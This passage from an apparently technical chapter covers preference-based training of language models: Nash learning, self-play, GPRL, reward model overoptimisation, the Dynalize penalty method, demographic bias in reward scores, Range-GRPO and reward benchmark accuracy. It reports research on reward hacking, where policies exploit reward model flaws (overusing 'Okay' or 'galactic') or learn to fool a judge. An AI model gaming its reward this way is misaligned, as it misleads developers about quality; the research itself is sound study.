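The update still requires a number, which for a response y and an opponent's response y′ is P(y beats y′) − 1/2, minus a KL penalty. The opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference model.

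Swamy and colleagues' *self-play preference optimisation*, from 2024, samples several responses from the current policy and rewards each with the share of comparisons it wins against the others, as in the all-pairs tournaments above. Suppose the policy writes E twice and F and G once each. With the preference model's predicted chances of 2/3 and 1/3, the rewards are 0.50 for each E, 0.44 for F and 0.56 for G. Training favours G because it beats E, the most common response. Once G is common, F's reward rises, whereas a fixed score would stay the same as the policy changed.

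Both methods would also keep C from determining the choice between A and B. Without a KL penalty, the solution is to always write A, because A beats each of the others 60% of the time. But the 40 astronomy students then get the response they like least, and the Pell Grant information still loses by 80% to 20%. The game is also a voting rule and, like the one it replaces, doesn't measure how much a voter cares.

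Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, combine comparisons with GRPO. Their preference model places every response on several circles, each meant to capture a different aspect of quality. On one circle, the score of response i against response j is the sine of the angle between them:

s(i, j) = sin(θ_i − θ_j)

With F at 0°, E at 120° and G at 240°, each response beats the next by 0.87, so a circle can represent preferences that a line cannot. The policy update then takes three steps:

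1. On each circle, the program averages a response's scores against the rest of its group.
2. It normalises these averages within the group, separately for each circle.
3. It multiplies each result by a weight that depends on the prompt, then adds them up to get one advantage per response.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with this method and with ordinary GRPO using a Bradley–Terry reward model built from the same preference data. After three passes, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 56.5% for the new method and 41.9% for GRPO, which had declined from an earlier peak.

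The benefit seems to come from normalising several aspects of quality separately, which GDPO does with ordinary scores, and probably not from the ability to represent circular preferences. One circle is enough to represent those, but the version with one circle reached only 44.2%, while the version with three reached 56.5%. Much of the lead depends on the adjustment for length. On the unadjusted win rate, the method scored 48.3% and the best older method 48.2%, though the new method's responses were much shorter.

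A monitor adds some protection by tracking how much of the variation in scores comes from each circle. If one circle's share rises too far above its starting value, the program reduces that circle's weight and raises the KL penalty. By the third pass, this gave a benefit of 3.7 points. But Umer and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't recover an aspect of quality that the preference model doesn't represent.

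| Method | Opponents | Number given to the update |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | A blend of the current policy and the reference model | Chance of winning minus 1/2, minus a KL deduction |
| Self-play | Other responses from the current policy | Share of comparisons won |
| General Preference Reinforcement Learning | The rest of the group, on several circles | Weighted sum of normalised advantages |

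### Errors that the policy finds

Even when a scalar could represent people's preferences, a reward model learns them imperfectly, and training searches for the responses it overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people at every stage of training would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model took their place, and smaller reward models learned from its labels. As a policy trained on a smaller model's score, that score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

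gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

The problem persists with 2026 models. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained 35-billion-parameter policies for clinical counselling and creative writing, with Bradley–Terry reward models fitted to human preferences. By the end of training, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Either word does little harm in a single response, but a reward model that scores one response at a time cannot detect that the policy uses it in most of its responses.

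Their remedy, called Dynalize, subtracts penalties that change during training:

r_t(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · (number of active penalties that y triggers)

Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses, along with their scores and whether GRPO encouraged them. It looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to favour and can add one penalty to a list. A smaller judge model checks every response against this list. If the penalty weight λ is 0.5, a reply that scores 1.2 but opens with a penalised "Okay" ends up with 0.7, less than a plain reply that scores 1.0. The program drops a penalty once none of the sampled responses trigger it.

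The table compares the two training methods by their results on outside quality benchmarks and by the reward model's own score near the end of training.

| Task and method | Best benchmark result | Final benchmark result | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Writing, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
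| Writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

In both tasks, the policy with the higher reward score performed worse. Penalties raised both the peak and the final result, so stopping the ordinary run at its peak would not have matched the penalized runs.

The penalties slowed the decline, but both runs still finished below their peaks. A penalty also always comes late, because the large model can find only patterns that have already spread. Use of "okay" grew as fast with Dynalize as without it until a penalty for it was applied. Retraining the reward model on the discovered patterns didn't prevent new exploits either. Baldo and colleagues also found repeated patterns in the policy's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. As with Beam's collapsed run, only a measure of quality separate from the reward revealed the damage.

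### Scores that depend on who is asking

Some errors show up only when scores are compared across prompts. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built pairs of prompts that differ only in a stated race or sex, and kept those where the difference shouldn't affect the answer. They scored the same responses under both prompts with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a public reward model. It scored the response higher under the white prompt in 69.0% of the race comparisons and under the male prompt in 73.8% of the sex comparisons. The average difference was about 0.24 points for both.

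Does this affect the policy? GRPO removes any amount that the reward model adds to all responses to a prompt, so a constant bonus of 0.24 would do nothing. But the bonus wasn't constant:

| Responses that the policy wrote for | Average gain under the white or male prompt |
|---|---|
| The white prompt | 0.331 |
| The black prompt | 0.153 |
| The male prompt | 0.379 |
| The female prompt | 0.088 |

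Changing the prompt from black to white therefore raises the scores of responses written for the white prompt by 0.178 points more than it raises the scores of responses written for the black prompt. For sex, the difference is 0.291. Subtracting the mean reward of each GRPO group does not remove these differences, and they reward the policy for answering the two demographic groups differently. After ordinary GRPO training, the policy did answer them differently. Its reward distributions for the two versions of a prompt were nearly the same at first and then moved apart.

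Averaging each response's score over both prompts would still rank a response with scores of 10 and 2 above one with two scores of 5. The method that gave the best open-ended responses instead takes the responses to both prompts, swaps words such as "he" and "she" where needed, and scores them all under the same prompt. If one set averages higher, the program adjusts the rewards to close the gap.

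This reduced the bias that training added but didn't eliminate it, so the policy still ended up less even-handed than it started. The word swap also can't handle names or indirect hints about a person. Someone must also decide when race or sex is irrelevant. Of 2,582 pairs, Demir and colleagues classed 379 as needing different answers, for example because the person's sex changes a health risk, and 466 as allowing either the same or different answers.

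### Passing on an interval

A score of 0.65 looks equally reliable whether the judge model is nearly certain or almost guessing. *Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) gives each response an interval instead of a single score. It sets the interval's width using the judge-based scorer's typical errors on a small labelled set with known rewards. As the policy changes, the method gives more weight to labelled examples that resemble the policy's new responses.

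Each interval has a midpoint c and a half-width h. The advantage adds up the differences between midpoints, with less weight on uncertain comparisons:

A_i = (1/G) · Σ_j w_ij · (c_i − c_j), where w_ij = λ / (h_i + h_j + λ)

If every interval shrinks to a point, all the weights are 1 and the formula gives GRPO's advantage without the division by the standard deviation. The paper works through a group of three, in which λ is 1:

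| Response | Interval | True reward | Advantage from midpoints | Advantage from intervals | Advantage from true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 to 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.113 | 0.082 | 0.040 |
| Second | 0.50 to 0.56 | 0.56 | −0.007 | 0.003 | 0.060 |
| Third | 0.40 to 0.46 | 0.40 | −0.107 | −0.085 | −0.100 |

The second response is actually the best, but its midpoint is slightly below the group's average, so training on midpoints discourages it. Using the intervals gives less weight to its loss against the first response, whose score is very uncertain, and the second response's advantage becomes positive. Shrinking each response's advantage according to its own uncertainty would not have fixed this, because shrinking can't change an advantage's sign.

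The correction is small, though, and training still encourages the first response about 30 times as strongly as the better second one. The interval, like every other signal used in the update, is reduced to one number per response.

On reasoning benchmarks, average accuracy with the method was higher than with the best competing method, by a relative 5.2% on familiar kinds of task and 7.0% on unfamiliar ones. The method needs labelled examples with known rewards, and it assumes that the judge's verdicts mean the same thing throughout training. That assumption fails when the policy learns to fool the judge. A response that exploits a flaw in the judge can get a high midpoint and a narrow interval.

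### What benchmark accuracy measures

Developers usually choose a reward model by its *pairwise accuracy*, or how often it scores the better of two responses higher, as on RewardBench.

A stricter test is whether the reward model can pick the best of several responses. A model that gets each comparison right 80% of the time would rank the best response above three worse ones only 51% of the time, if its errors were independent. Most items in RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues released in 2025, have one good response and three worse ones, so guessing gives 25%. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it, on average, than on the original RewardBench.

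*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses both kinds of test on prompts from real users. On helpfulness, GPT-4o scored 81.5% on pairs but 63.9% when one response had to beat every alternative. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 93.8% on RewardBench but only 65.3% on *RMB*'s helpfulness pairs, and it came 14th of 19 models overall. A high score on one benchmark may not carry over to another.

An overall average can also hide a trade-off. Among the strongest models, those that ranked high on helpfulness tended to rank low on harmlessness, with a correlation of −0.57 between the two rankings. The separate results are therefore more useful than the average to a developer who needs a reward model for one purpose.

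### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

Lambert calls reward model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because it stands in for the quality of the trained policy, which stands in for what people want. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how well accuracy predicts policy quality. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, reversing a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies of it. They then used each copy to improve a policy and evaluated the result with the "true" model.

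The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's result was 0.75 when the reward model picked the best of several responses and 0.61 when it was used to train the policy with PPO. Accuracy is useful for ruling out bad reward models, but reward models with similar accuracy often produced quite different policies. With PPO, the most accurate reward model typically produced about the second-best of the nine policies.

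A simple model shows what accuracy could tell a developer in the best case. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent random noise, with both normally distributed. The share of an improvement in score that reflects real quality is then

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

This share is one half at 75% pairwise accuracy and about nine tenths at 90%. Under these assumptions, true quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. The results fit this pattern in one of Wen and colleagues' settings, but in another, true quality fell under nearly every reward model. True quality falls only if the reward model makes the same error across a certain kind of response, such as stories about galaxies, and pairwise accuracy doesn't distinguish such errors from random noise.

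Their experiment may even overstate how well accuracy predicts training results, because the reward models differed only in how many random label errors they had learned from, whereas real ones also differ in size, data and biases. On the other hand, they ran PPO without a KL penalty, which makes over-optimisation more likely. Razin and colleagues' results on reward variance and Raychev and colleagues' on judges also indicate a weak link between accuracy and training results, so the finding isn't peculiar to this set-up.

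Better tests help somewhat. Scoring five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation with PPO results from 0.64 to 0.67. Zhou and colleagues found that their best-of-several test was generally better than pairs at predicting how well a reward model selects responses, and that the original RewardBench predicted it poorly. But they tested only selection from five responses, not reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues tested PPO and found that a high RewardBench 2 score did not guarantee a good policy, especially when the reward model and the policy came from different base models.

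### When people disagree about the answer

A reward model's measured accuracy also depends on labels that people dispute. When Zhou and colleagues' annotators judged the same pairs, they agreed with one another 70% of the time on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness. This disagreement may limit how accurately a reward model can predict one annotator's choices.

The answer depends on where the disagreement comes from. Suppose annotators choose independently, and the reward model always picks the response that most people prefer.

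- If all pairs are equally hard, each annotator picks the popular response with some probability q, and two annotators agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Setting this to 0.70 gives q = 0.82, so the reward model can reach 82%.
- If 40% of pairs are obvious and the other 60% are coin flips, annotators again agree 70% of the time. The reward model gets all the obvious pairs and half of the rest, which is 70%.

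For any mixture of difficulties, the highest possible accuracy at predicting one annotator's choices is between 70% and 82% for helpfulness and between 86% and 92% for harmlessness. A reward model that scores 75% on helpfulness may therefore be close to the best possible accuracy.

Much higher figures usually mean that the benchmark contains easier pairs or that its labels don't come from a single annotator, but they can also mean that the reward model has learned the habits of whoever produced the labels. Zhou and colleagues' annotators agreed with RewardBench's labels on only 74.8% of the helpfulness pairs they checked, so a reward model that scores above 90% matches such labels more closely than people do. Their own benchmark has a similar weakness, since GPT-4 produced its labels and people agreed with them 75.4% of the time on helpfulness and 78.0% on harmlessness. GPT-4o may rank first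 on it partly because its judgments resemble those of GPT-4, a related model.

The benchmark didn't become a better predictor when each pair was weighted by how consistently two large language models judged it. A developer choosing between reward models that score 80% and 82% on disputed labels would probably learn more by doing a short training run with each and having people compare the resulting responses.
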